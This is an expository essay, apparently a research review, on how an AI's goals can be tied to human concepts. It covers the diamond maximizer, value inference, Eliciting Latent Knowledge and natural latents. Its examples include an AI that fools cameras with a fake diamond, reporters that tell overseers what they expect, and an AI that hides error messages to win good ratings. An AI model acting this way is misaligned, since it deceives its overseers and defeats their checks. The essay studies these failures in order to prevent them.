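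This is a claim about what to value, so physics can't establish it. Yudkowsky compares someone who has stopped caring about warmth with someone who now values the motion of particles. Both are consistent, so a confused person can't decide which to become just by trying to be consistent. Yudkowsky appeals instead to the intuitions the person already has. It would be strange to value nothing just because the lowest level of physics doesn't resemble the pictures in our heads.

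The rule works well for depression. Depression consists of the linked symptoms, so the sister should want to be rid of them. The rule is harder to apply if the old concept covered two different things. In Yudkowsky's example, people valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one kind of warmth, and then have to decide whether they still care about both.

Ghosts don't turn out to be made of anything. The closest case in the article is someone who thought that heat was a fluid called caloric and that this fluid made warm things good. If they looked for the nearest real thing to caloric, they might end up valuing electricity. Yudkowsky instead suggests returning to how they felt about warmth before they had the theory, and applying those feelings to the world as it is. Someone who believed that goodness is whatever God wants, and then stopped believing in God, could do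 the same. So could the woman in the ghost example, who presumably loved her family before anyone taught her about ancestors.

Sometimes there are no earlier feelings to go back to. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who are born with the sense that whatever their Hive Queen commands is right, and then begin to suspect that she doesn't know everything. They must either adapt that sense or give it up.

Going back can also discard too much. Christian beliefs about souls seem to have contributed to the movement against slavery, so if we removed every moral view that grew out of a factual mistake, we might lose some of our best ones. Yudkowsky leaves open which views an AI should preserve. Nobody can yet predict which rule would lead to results that horrify us, so one option in the article is to let a single person look at the results and choose.

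### When an AI revises its own physics

So far the AI has had a better model than the person. But an AI that learns will also replace its own models, and its goal has to carry over to each new one. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explores this with an AI whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond seems easy to define as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms, so the example sets aside the complexity of human values.

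Suppose an AI's programmers know about atoms but not nuclei. To keep the AI's goal meaningful, they restrict it to hypotheses in which the universe consists of indivisible atoms. Carbon is type 6, and each atom has a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the type-6 atoms whose lists contain exactly four others of type 6. The AI has unlimited computing power and can apply this count to any future it considers.

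Then the AI sees the results of experiments in nuclear physics. None of its hypotheses contain protons, so it can't do what we would expect, which is to conclude that a carbon atom has a nucleus with six protons and go on making diamonds. The simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence is that the universe is made of indivisible atoms and includes a gigantic computer, which simulates nuclear and quantum physics and sends the results to the AI's camera. So the AI tries to maximize the amount of diamond in the universe outside the simulation. It isn't clear what it would then do, but we have no reason to expect it to make much diamond.

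Kosoy's fixed model could avoid this failure if it were vague enough about what carbon is. Removing all restrictions on the AI's hypotheses creates a different problem. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, considers every program that might be generating its observations, so it would easily discover nuclear physics. But nobody has a general rule for finding the diamonds inside an arbitrary program. Its designers could therefore give it goals only about its inputs, and if they asked for pictures of diamonds, it would arrange to show itself pictures.

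The diamond-maker lacks a way to attach its old goal to its new model, a step Arbital calls utility rebinding. According to the article, nobody has even a candidate formula for this. De Blanc's map is arguably a candidate for very small models, but it doesn't scale.

A formula would also have to settle questions that the original goal left open. One is whether the AI should count a diamond made of carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. The programmers had no view, because they didn't know about neutrons. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* stipulates that any nucleus with six protons counts. We can't settle such questions about people by stipulation. We are used to caring about whole human minds, but minds have parts, and chimpanzees share some of them. The facts about a chimpanzee's brain don't determine how much we should care about chimpanzees.

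When the AI is unsure, it could ask its programmers. But its goal would then have to include a definition of "programmer", which could fail in the same way. An AI that expected its programmers to be made of indivisible carbon atoms might not recognize them once its model of the world contained only quantum fields.

Another option is to identify diamond by its structure. The programmers would write a search for things that are each bonded to four similar things in a tetrahedral arrangement, and the AI would rerun it whenever its model changed. If the search found several candidates, the AI would ask the programmers which one they meant, rather than spreading its efforts across all of them. This works only if the programmers understand the form of the AI's models well enough to write the search, so the models can't be arbitrary programs.

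An AI could run into this problem without discovering new physics. A realistic system would use different concepts for different tasks, such as wings for designing an aeroplane and atoms for chemistry. It might well find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it revised its physics.

One commenter on the article argued that the difficulty mostly comes from writing the goal by hand. If an AI learns from its observations what a "programmer" is, it can use the same ability to work out what a programmer is under a new theory. A chemistry student who hears about protons for the first time doesn't lose the concept of carbon. The commenter accepted that getting an AI to care about the outside world at all is a real problem, but thought the diamond example was a strange way to approach it.

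This objection applies strongly to modern neural networks, because nobody writes their concepts by hand. But even if the AI's concept of diamond improves as it learns, its goal might not update to match. Training might attach the goal to an internal variable that tracks diamond fairly well at the time. If the network later develops a better variable for diamond, the AI could understand exactly what diamond is and still pursue whatever activates the old one.

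## Can choices or feedback show which variable a person means?

An AI could get evidence about which variable a person means by watching what people choose or by having people judge what it does. Both kinds of evidence leave gaps, and some of the gaps remain however much evidence there is. Training could therefore still attach the system's goal to a variable that only resembles the intended one.

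### Separating aims from mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning is the usual method for working out what someone wants from what they do. Most versions assume that people choose well, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, so an AI has to infer their aims and their mistakes together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't separate the two.

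Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation between −1 and 1, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes the person's good sense, biases and forgetfulness. The resulting behaviour is a policy π, which gives an action for every situation. A planner and a reward function fit the person if p(R) = π. They assume that the AI already knows π perfectly, so it can predict everything the person will do and would learn nothing more by watching.

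Even then, every reward function fits, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and outputs π anyway. Three of the fitting pairs are especially simple. Suppose the sister of the man in the care home pays his fees every month but forgets once. Most of us would say that she wanted to pay and made a mistake. An AI could instead adopt any of these accounts:

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the sister |
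|---|---|---|
| Rational (p_g): takes the action with the highest immediate reward | R_π: 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wanted to pay each time she paid, and wanted to forget when she forgot |
| Anti-rational (−p_g): takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −R_π: −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always wants to do something else and always fails |
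| Indifferent (p_π): follows π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |

All three predict her behaviour perfectly, but none would make the AI useful to her. With the first, the AI would see no reason to remind her about the fees. With the second, it would try to stop her from paying them. With the third, it would have no reason to do anything.

Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how simple a pair is by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Applying a fitting pair's planner to its reward yields π and takes very little extra code, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than π. Building each pair in the table from π also takes very little extra code, so these pairs are about as simple as a fitting pair can be.

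A sensible account of a person needs more detail. In one experiment, irrelevant information (the last digits of people's social security numbers) changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include the size of this effect and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also need a definition of a mistake, and people differ on what counts as one. One study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is probably more complex than the three in the table.

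Their result about reversed values doesn't depend on that argument. Take the correct pair (p, R) and reverse the sign of every reward. Then define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of any reward function before using it. The two reversals cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The new pair is about as simple as the correct one, but it makes everything the person wants into something they want to avoid.

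Both results depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible pair had the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann consider only languages that can briefly express operations like reversing a sign. This seems fair to me, because choosing a language that favours the sensible pair would require knowing which pair that is.

They also ask how badly an AI could do if it knew nothing about the reward. A policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best policy for the true reward. An earlier theorem from Everitt and colleagues shows that, for any policy, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. This is a worst-case result and doesn't imply that such a reward is likely.

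A shard theorist would say that the anti-rational planner isn't a serious possibility. Someone who reliably goes out for ice cream likes ice cream, and nobody buys it every time because they hate it. On this view, goals and rationality aren't separate parts of a person that could each have its sign reversed. That is probably true of people, but the AI would have to learn it from something other than π.

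### Values that no choice affects

Even if the sister were perfectly rational and the AI knew it, her choices would leave out much of what she values, because her concern for people she can't affect makes no difference to her decisions. Two women could make the same choices in every situation they ever face, though one hopes that a man who disappeared ten years ago is happy and the other doesn't care. An AI that could find him would need to know whether the woman it was working for cared about him.

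Decision theorists have proved that a consistent agent's choices can determine its utility function, but the proofs require far more choices than anyone makes. Savage's proof, for example, requires the agent to compare every possible way of assigning outcomes to states of the world, including many nonsensical ones that nobody could face as real options.

An AI would have to guess the rest from the values people do show. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem. He argues that human values have a rational structure, so an AI can infer some of them from others. If the sister pays for a nurse because she doesn't want her brother to be in pain, she probably doesn't want strangers to be in pain either. This seems a good way to fill many of the gaps, but it adds an assumption about how values fit together. The inferences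 are also only probable, so the AI could still be wrong about one of the two women.

### The diamond in the vault

Developers could ask the women about the missing man. Feedback has an advantage over watching choices because it can cover situations that a person will never face, but people can judge only what they see and understand.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The vault's machinery is too complicated for people to operate. The AI has a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI takes the actions whose predicted footage people like best. Some of these actions would stop a thief. Others would let the thief take the diamond but leave a convincing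 fake in its place, and the footage would look just as good.

To predict the footage correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the fake. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People would train it on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers honestly when they aren't.

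To test this idea, they assume that the predictor and the people both reason with causal graphs like the sister's, but with different variables. Training might then produce either of two reporters:

- The direct translator works out the human variables from the predictor's variables. Suppose the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, and people have a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in the robber's bag". The translator looks through the points until it finds the diamond, then gives the matching value.
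- The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted footage. It works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

The two reporters give the same answers in every case that people can check, so the training data don't favour either. If people mislabel some cases, the data favour the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes. Demski's bridge-building AI had the same problem. The reporters disagree only when the AI finds a kind of tampering that people can't detect. The translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

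One remedy is to get labels from someone who knows more than the observers. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator uses number 9. An observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer, while the direct translator gives the right one.

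But this remedy fails against a better simulator, one that uses human concepts more thoroughly than any person would. It checks all hundred weaknesses, so it catches everything the operator can think of and matches all the labels. But if the AI tampers with the camera by exploiting a fact about transistors that no person knows, the simulator has no concept for this and reports that the diamond is safe.

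A penalty on complexity doesn't reliably favour the translator over the human simulator either. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator needs only a rule for each concept. But those rules may become more complicated as the predictor's model grows, while the simulator stays the same size. If the predictor describes the room in terms of fields rather than objects, the rule for "diamond" could be longer than a description of human reasoning.

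Another proposal is that people, with AI help, adopt whichever model of the world predicts best and use it to label the data. Christiano and colleagues object that the best model might not contain the concepts "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could predict the footage very well but would no longer know how to answer the question. This is the ontology mismatch again, which they treat as a central difficulty.

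Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails. They admit that a real network would be much messier than a causal graph. Their counterexamples therefore show that nobody has a method that is guaranteed to work, but not how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator. They also consider only questions with clear answers, such as whether a diamond is in a room, and they expect each human variable to correspond to some function of the predictor's variables. No such function exists for ghosts, and perhaps no agreed one exists for depression. Even a complete solution to their problem would therefore leave part of the pointers problem open.

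### ARC's work since 2021

The report predicted significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or in understanding why the problem is hard. In 2024, Lang and colleagues still described it as unsolved. By then ARC had changed its approach. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the diamond example again and proposes a way to distinguish predictions in which the diamond stays in the vault from those in which it only appears to. The method is to find the usual reason the predictor outputs footage of a diamond, presumably that the diamond is there, and to flag any case where the same footage has a different cause. This might detect misleading footage without anyone having to locate a variable for "diamond" in the network.

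To do this, researchers need to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings. *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes how ARC adopted the narrower goal of beating random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. Sampling means running the network on many random inputs and observing the outputs, which can easily miss a rare disaster. ARC wants to calculate the network's behaviour, including rare events, from its structure. In 2026, ARC launched a public contest to improve its methods for simple networks with random weights. These networks are still far from a trained model that can predict a burglary.

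Christiano has since returned to lead ARC. In *Returning to ARC*, he says the plan depends mainly on two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The other is that explaining a network's behaviour isn't much harder than producing that behaviour by training, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks that if it fails, this may well be clear within 6 to 12 months.

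The plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* makes anomaly detection optional, but it calls for a mathematically defined function that scores how good the model's outputs are, or perhaps how good states of the world are. The function may be slow and impractical to compute, but someone still has to specify what it measures. Good explanations would help show whether a system is doing what its developers specified, but they wouldn't provide the specification.

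### Evaluators who see part of what happens

Besides studying what the AI represents, as ARC does, researchers can study what the evaluator believes. Lang and colleagues proved that training on the judgments of people who see only part of the situation can reward an AI for appearing to perform well at the expense of its actual performance. They then asked whether developers could avoid this problem if they knew exactly what each evaluator believed.

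In Lang and colleagues' model, G(s) is the true value of a course of events s, and B(s | o) is the probability that the evaluator gives to s after seeing o. The evaluator's estimate of the value is an average over the possibilities:

V(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s)

Evaluators comparing two observations are more likely to prefer the one with the higher V, and the size of the difference determines how much more likely. With unlimited comparisons, the developers can therefore recover V up to a constant. But they want G, which they have to infer from the averages.

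Several versions of G often give the same averages. Suppose an AI installs some software, and the log looks the same whether or not the AI suppressed the error messages. The evaluator thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. If success is worth 6 without suppression and 4 with it, the average is 5. The average is also 5 if success is worth −10 without suppression and 20 with it. The evaluator would give the same feedback with either set of values, but an AI trained on the second set would have a reason to suppress error messages.

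Lang and colleagues prove that another value function G′ fits the feedback as well as G if and only if two conditions hold. Apart from a constant, G′ − G must average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every possible observation. G′ must also be a sum of rewards for individual states, which rules out some candidates. Lang and colleagues call the remaining differences between G′ and G the ambiguity. If there are none, the feedback determines the right behaviour.

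In another of their examples, the ambiguity disappears. An AI has to install a package, and the log is empty if the installation succeeds. The AI can also produce a long, detailed log, which the evaluator would rather not read. If the evaluator tends to interpret an empty log as a sign that the AI didn't install the package, ordinary training teaches the AI to produce the long log. Once the developers account for this suspicion, they can recover the evaluator's true values from the feedback, and the AI learns to install the package without producing the long log.

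The experiments used simulated evaluators in four versions of these two tasks. Ordinary training never produced the best behaviour, while training that took the evaluator's beliefs into account produced it in three of the four. In the fourth, the AI kept hiding errors because of the ambiguity. The theory also predicted ambiguity in one of the successful cases, and Lang and colleagues attributed that success to luck.

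The developers' description of the evaluator's beliefs needn't be perfect, because if there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in it lead to only small errors in the inferred values. A bigger problem is that B requires a probability for every possible course of events, and nobody has that. When you watch an AI install software, you probably have little more than a few beliefs about whether it worked and whether the AI was honest.

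### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Lang and Forré's model needs only a few beliefs of this kind, because each rating in the model is a weighted sum of the features the person thinks are present. If developers know what the person believed in each case, they can solve for the weights.

For example, suppose we want to write stories for a child called Alice, and we know that children care about exactly four features. Alice rates four stories:

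| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

From story 2, the weights for non-linear storytelling and moral lessons add up to 1. From story 4, three times the first weight plus twice the second is 4. So the weight is 2 for non-linear storytelling and −1 for moral lessons. Story 1 then gives −2 for rule-breaking, and story 3 gives 1 for scariness. We can now predict Alice's opinion of any story whose features we know.

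This works because the stories vary in enough ways. Lang and Forré call a model of someone's beliefs complete if the ratings leave no ambiguity about the true value of any course of events. A sufficient condition is that the true features λ(ξ) of every possible course of events ξ are a weighted sum of the features ε(o) that the person believed were present in the observations o they rated:

λ(ξ) = Σ Z(ξ, o) ε(o)

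The true value of ξ is then the sum of the person's ratings with the same coefficients Z(ξ, o). If we know nothing about the weights in advance, this condition is also necessary.

Feedback can show how much an evaluator cares about something even if she misjudges some cases. Suppose a programmer rates four pieces of code, one of which has a security flaw that she doesn't notice. She never believes that a flaw is present, so her ratings contain no information about how much she dislikes flaws, and even a value function that rewards flaws fits them perfectly. If she also rates a fifth piece and notices a flaw in it, her ratings are enough to determine how much she dislikes flaws, even though she still misjudges the other piece, because the developers know which flaw she saw and which she missed.

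Prior knowledge can replace some of the data. If we knew that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree, and vice versa, we could leave out Alice's third story and still find all her weights. Lang and Forré also describe a hand that moves around a two-by-two grid and should press a button. The person watching sees the grid only from below and can't tell one row from the other. If the developers assume nothing about the person's values, the feedback is consistent with rewarding a press in one arrangement and punishing it in the mirror image. If they assume that mirror images have equal value and that only pressing can earn a reward, the feedback determines the values completely.

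All of this requires developers to know the person's features and beliefs exactly, which nobody does for a real evaluator. Lang and Forré suggest using a larger model that covers the true one, meaning it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model can. If the covering model is also complete, developers can recover the true values without finding the person's list of features. But a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers, so a longer list of candidate features may require more feedback or stronger assumptions.

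One paper proposes taking the candidate features from the internal representations of a large pretrained network. This would work if a linear function could translate the network's features into the person's, and if the same function could translate the network's estimate of the person's beliefs into their actual beliefs. The paper has no experiments to test either condition. Its mathematics is convincing, but it replaces the pointers problem with the question of whether such a translation exists.

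### How people infer one another's values

People work out each other's values every day, and often agree on what those values are. If the sister told you that she had forgotten to pay the fees, you wouldn't wonder whether she secretly wanted her brother thrown out. So the problem must be solvable in practice, at least for beings like us.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but point out that their theorem applies to people as well as machines. If we reach similar conclusions from behaviour that doesn't determine them, we must share assumptions that favour some explanations over others. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they include views about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They hope a small set would be enough for an AI to infer the rest from data.

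Asking people about their values doesn't remove the need for these assumptions. What the sister says about her brother is also part of her behaviour, so it belongs to π. To use it as evidence, an AI has to assume something about when people are sincere and how well they know themselves. Such assumptions are reasonable for most people most of the time. But people's accounts of their own values can change even with the order of the questions, so the AI also has to judge which answers to trust.

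Some of the shared assumptions may come from how we understand ourselves. I know what it is like to forget a bill, so when you forget one, I use the same explanation. A shard theorist has suggested that people learn about each other largely by reusing the concepts they apply to themselves. It would then be very unnatural to see yourself as wanting happiness and everyone else as wanting misery and failing to get it. If this is right, nobody would have to write the assumptions out, but an AI would have to learn concepts in a similar enough way to end up with the same ones.

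Even good assumptions of this kind might not be enough for a powerful AI. People developed theirs by dealing with each other in ordinary situations, where a wrong guess usually leads to a correction. Those assumptions may not settle strange cases like the permanently sedated brother. Our guesses about each other also depend on having similar world models. When you infer that the sister is worried, you use your own variable for worry, which probably matches hers quite closely. An AI that accepted all our assumptions about people might still lack a variable for worry.

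## When do two minds share a latent variable?

If learning about the world tended to give every good learner a variable for worry, an AI would very probably have one. Wentworth hopes the same is true of most of the concepts people use. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves exactly when a latent variable in one mind's model must also be present in another's, however differently the two models work.

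### What matters at a distance

If you are standing across a field from an oak, the positions of its individual molecules make almost no difference to you, but its height, shape and location affect what you see and whether you would walk into it. Wentworth thinks natural abstractions mostly consist of information that, like the oak's height, still matters far from its source. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, he gives the example of a water bottle. It contains an astronomical number of particles, but six numbers are enough to describe its position and orientation.

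Temperature works the same way. Measuring one small region of a gas at equilibrium in a sealed container gives you a very precise temperature, which tells you something about the gas at the far end. Almost nothing else you could measure in that region would, because collisions between molecules scramble the information.

Wentworth proved a general result of this kind, the telephone theorem, for worlds where things directly affect only what is near them. Over a long enough distance, noise wipes out all information except what every step along the way preserves almost perfectly.

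The natural abstraction hypothesis includes the further claims that many kinds of mind will form concepts from the surviving information, and that most human concepts are of this kind. Wentworth's evidence includes how quickly babies learn words. A baby can learn "apple" from one or two examples. If the baby had to consider every possible way of sorting one-megabyte pictures into apples and everything else, it would need about 2 to the power of a million examples, so babies must already have a good idea of which things are likely to have names. This is strong evidence that people share a stock of candidate concepts, but weaker evidence about AI, because people also share a type of brain. Wentworth acknowledged in the interview that his mathematics did not yet cover which agents would converge on the same concepts.

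Information can also travel in only some directions. In the interviewer's example, a house with a directional antenna broadcasts an episode of *The Simpsons*. The episode is common to the house and a cone of air, and absent everywhere else. So we need to ask whether a concept is natural for particular parts of the world.

### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell's theory concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, and two parts of the world, X_1 and X_2. Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of X_1 and X_2, but may use different latent variables, Λ_A and Λ_B, to arrive at those probabilities. For instance, in *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice thinks of a list of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a complicated neural network.

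*A visual guide to natural latents* explains the theory with a mixed field of tulips and sunflowers. The tulips are all red and less than a metre tall, and the sunflowers are yellow and mostly over 1.5 metres. Let X_1 be a plant's height and X_2 its colour. Knowing one helps you guess the other because both depend on the plant's species, which is a latent variable.

A latent Λ mediates between X_1 and X_2 if they are independent once you know Λ:

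P[X_1, X_2 | Λ] = P[X_1 | Λ] P[X_2 | Λ]

Species does this. Once you know a plant is a tulip, its exact height tells you nothing more about its shade of red.

A latent is redundant if you can work it out from X_1 alone and also from X_2 alone:

Λ = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)

Species does this too, because either the height or the colour is enough to identify the plant. In practice there will be some doubt, so Wentworth and Lorell also allow an error ε:

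H(Λ | X_1) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X_2) ≤ ε

H is entropy, the average uncertainty that remains about Λ, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit before you see the result.

Mediation requires a latent to contain all the information that X_1 and X_2 share, and redundancy requires it to contain nothing else. If you label everything in the field "plant", the label is redundant but doesn't explain why the tall ones are yellow. A full record of each plant's height and colour mediates perfectly, but you can't reconstruct it from the height alone. A natural latent satisfies both conditions. Temperature is approximately a natural latent for two well-separated regions of a gas, since you can measure it in either one and the regions share almost no other information.

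Wentworth and Lorell call X_1 and X_2 observables, but nobody needs to observe them. In the gas example, they are the detailed states of the molecules, which nobody sees. This matters for values because people care about places they will never visit. The theory requires only that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to what those places contain.

### The translation theorem

The central result is that a mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose Λ mediates between X_1 and X_2, so that they are independent given Λ, and R is redundant, so that you can compute it from either X_1 or X_2. Suppose that after learning Λ, you still thought R could have either of two values, with probabilities p and 1 − p. Because X_1 and X_2 are independent given Λ, the two computations of R would disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). But both computations give R, so they never disagree. Therefore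 p must be 0 or 1, which means that Λ determines R.

If the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty left about R is at most ε_med + 2ε_red, where ε_med is the error in mediation and ε_red the error in redundancy.

Now suppose that Alice's latent is natural, and therefore redundant. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's latent mediates, as it will if it fully explains how X_1 and X_2 are related. Bob's latent then determines Alice's. Bob might divide the field into "snarks" and "boojums", with slightly different cut-offs for height and colour, and Alice could still translate his words into "tulip" and "sunflower". If Bob's latent is also natural, the two latents determine each other.

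Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse: if Alice wants a guarantee that holds for any latent Bob might use, her latent has to be natural. They assume that her latent mediates, since otherwise she could use a constant, which is a function of anything. They then show that it must also be redundant. Bob could use X_1 itself as his latent. X_1 counts as a mediator because once you know X_1, learning X_2 can't tell you anything more about it. Alice's guarantee then implies that her latent is a function of X_1. Bob could equally have used X_2, so her latent must also be a function of X_2, and is therefore redundant by definition.

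A Bob who uses X_1 as his latent has a strange mind, because his only concept for a field of flowers is a list of their heights. The converse shows what Alice needs to be safe against every possible Bob, including this one. A real AI might well have a variable for a concept that isn't natural, but the reason would have to come from how it learns.

To apply this to the pointers problem, let Alice be a person and Bob an AI. If something Alice values is a natural latent, Bob's model must contain it in some form. The argument also suggests how to find it. Alice takes a value of Bob's latent, has his model generate an example of X_1 from it, and applies f_1. Every example will give the same answer, the value of her own latent. With a neural network, she would first have to discover which internal numbers correspond to Bob's latent, and the theorem doesn't help with that.

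### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a biased coin. Carol thinks every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She makes 1,000 flips (X_1) and records their median, which is heads if most of the flips were heads and tails if most were tails. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips (X_2).

The coin's bias mediates exactly, because the flips are independent once you know it. The median of the first batch is almost redundant, because Carol can read it off the first batch with certainty and the second batch nearly always has the same median. If she sees only the second batch, her average uncertainty about the first batch's median is about 0.058 bits, by exact calculation.

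We can check this roughly. Carol can estimate the bias to within about 0.03 from a thousand flips, so she will be unsure of the other median only if the bias is between about 0.47 and 0.53. The chance of this is 6%, and her uncertainty is then close to 1 bit, so it averages about 0.06 bits.

The theorem now gives a bound of 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. So anyone who knows the bias, or any other latent that makes the two batches independent, can work out Carol's median with at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty on average. A more careful calculation halves the bound, because one of the two redundancy conditions holds exactly.

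The median isn't a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate. If the first batch has 900 heads, Carol should expect about 900 in the second, but she couldn't predict that from "mostly heads" alone. The bias is a better candidate. She can learn very little about it from one flip, but large batches make it nearly redundant. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* treats dogs the same way. You can learn the general properties of dogs from a thousand chosen at random, and you would learn nearly the same thing from another random thousand.

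### How close a latent can get

Many pairs of variables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if X_1 and X_2 always obey some rule f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2) and are otherwise independent. *Two Classical Answers to "What Do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) shows that a little noise can eliminate an exact natural latent. Suppose X_1 is a fair coin toss and X_2 is a copy of the result, so the result is an exact natural latent. Now suppose that 1% of the time a new toss replaces the copy. X_1 and X_2 still share 0.955 bits of information, but you can no longer compute any informative variable with certainty from X_1 alone and also from X_2 alone.

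So the theory has to rely on approximation, and *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) calculates how good the approximation can be. Two people watch a room through cameras in opposite corners. Let r_1 be how much the second camera would add to what the first viewer knows about the latent, and r_2 the same with the cameras exchanged. Let m be the information the cameras share that the latent fails to explain. Then for any latent,

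r_1 + r_2 = (L − S) + m

where L is all the information the latent carries about the two pictures and S is the information they share. A full explanation makes m zero, but it usually has to carry more information than the cameras share, so L is greater than S and at least one viewer is left with some uncertainty.

If the pictures follow bell curves with correlation ρ, and the latent explains everything they share, the larger of r_1 and r_2 is at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ). At a correlation of 0.8, this minimum is about 0.42 bits. Leaving 7% of the shared information unexplained lowers it to about 0.26 bits. The minimum for a full explanation rises towards half a bit as the pictures become more alike, but is zero when they are identical. Similarly, after Alice has seen a long run of die rolls, an equally long run of Bob's would tell her about half a bit more about the die's bias, however long the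 runs are.

The same writer's *Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents* acknowledges that the world isn't Gaussian. Still, some unavoidable error is probably typical of noisy data, and how much it matters depends on the concept. Losing half a bit makes a temperature reading only slightly less precise, but the same loss would be serious for whether someone is well or unwell, which carries at most one bit of information.

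A latent can also be redundant in a weaker sense. A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gives the example of a bathroom where the temperature affects whether the mirror fogs and whether you have goose pimples. If both change at about the same temperature, then once you've looked at the mirror, checking your skin adds almost no information about the temperature. But you still don't know the exact temperature. The theorem requires a latent you can determine from what you observe, such as "warm or cold".

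Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that a readable latent exists whenever the weaker kind does, but two other researchers found a fatal flaw in the proof. A year later, Lorell used language models to find a new proof, which the proof checker Lean verified. Lorell reports in *Redux: Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (2026) that the readable latent's total error is at most 1,771 times that of the original. Contributors have since reduced this factor to 96, and Lorell's numerical tests suggest the true value is around 2. With a factor of 96, a latent whose errors total 0.01 bits guarantees a readable one whose errors total less than 1 bit.

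In practice, world models contain many latents at different levels of generality, such as "terrier", "dog" and "animal". *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) describes Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which scores a model on whether each latent carries only the information that a particular set of observations has in common. If two models both get a perfect score, then each concept in one, taken together with the more general concepts above it, corresponds to a concept in the other. Wentworth and Lorell's result for two natural latents is the special case with a single latent. A perfect score is hard to achieve because any one observation has to be enough to work out every latent above it, which is like having to learn what dogs are like from a single dog.

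### Agents who almost agree

The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree about X_1 and X_2, though they can disagree about everything else. A person and an AI might nearly agree on everyday matters. But the AI will often predict better than the person, and close agreement isn't always enough.

Wentworth and Lorell show this with an example in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). A channel carries a million-bit message, with input X_1 and output X_2. Alice is almost certain that the channel works perfectly. She assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion, to the possibility that it is broken and its output is random. Bob is almost certain that it is broken and assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to the possibility that it works.

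Alice's and Bob's predictions are only about 50 bits apart by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which de Blanc also used to compare models. This is because 50 bits of evidence would convince either of them of the other's view. Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message. Bob's is empty, since he thinks the input and output have nothing in common. Both latents satisfy the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. So agents whose predictions are similar by this measure don't always have similar natural latents.

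Some readers doubted that this is a defect. Alice and Bob believe they live in very different worlds, so perhaps they should have different concepts. Scientists sometimes change their whole picture of a subject after reading one decisive paper's abstract, which contains very little information compared with the subject itself. Another reader thought a realistic agent would keep a separate latent for each hypothesis, rather than derive one from the mixture. I find these replies convincing about the channel, but they don't remove the difficulty for alignment. The sister of the man in the care home would still want the AI to know what she means by "what happened to him", even if she were almost certain that the home's daily log records it and the AI were almost certain that someone makes the log up.

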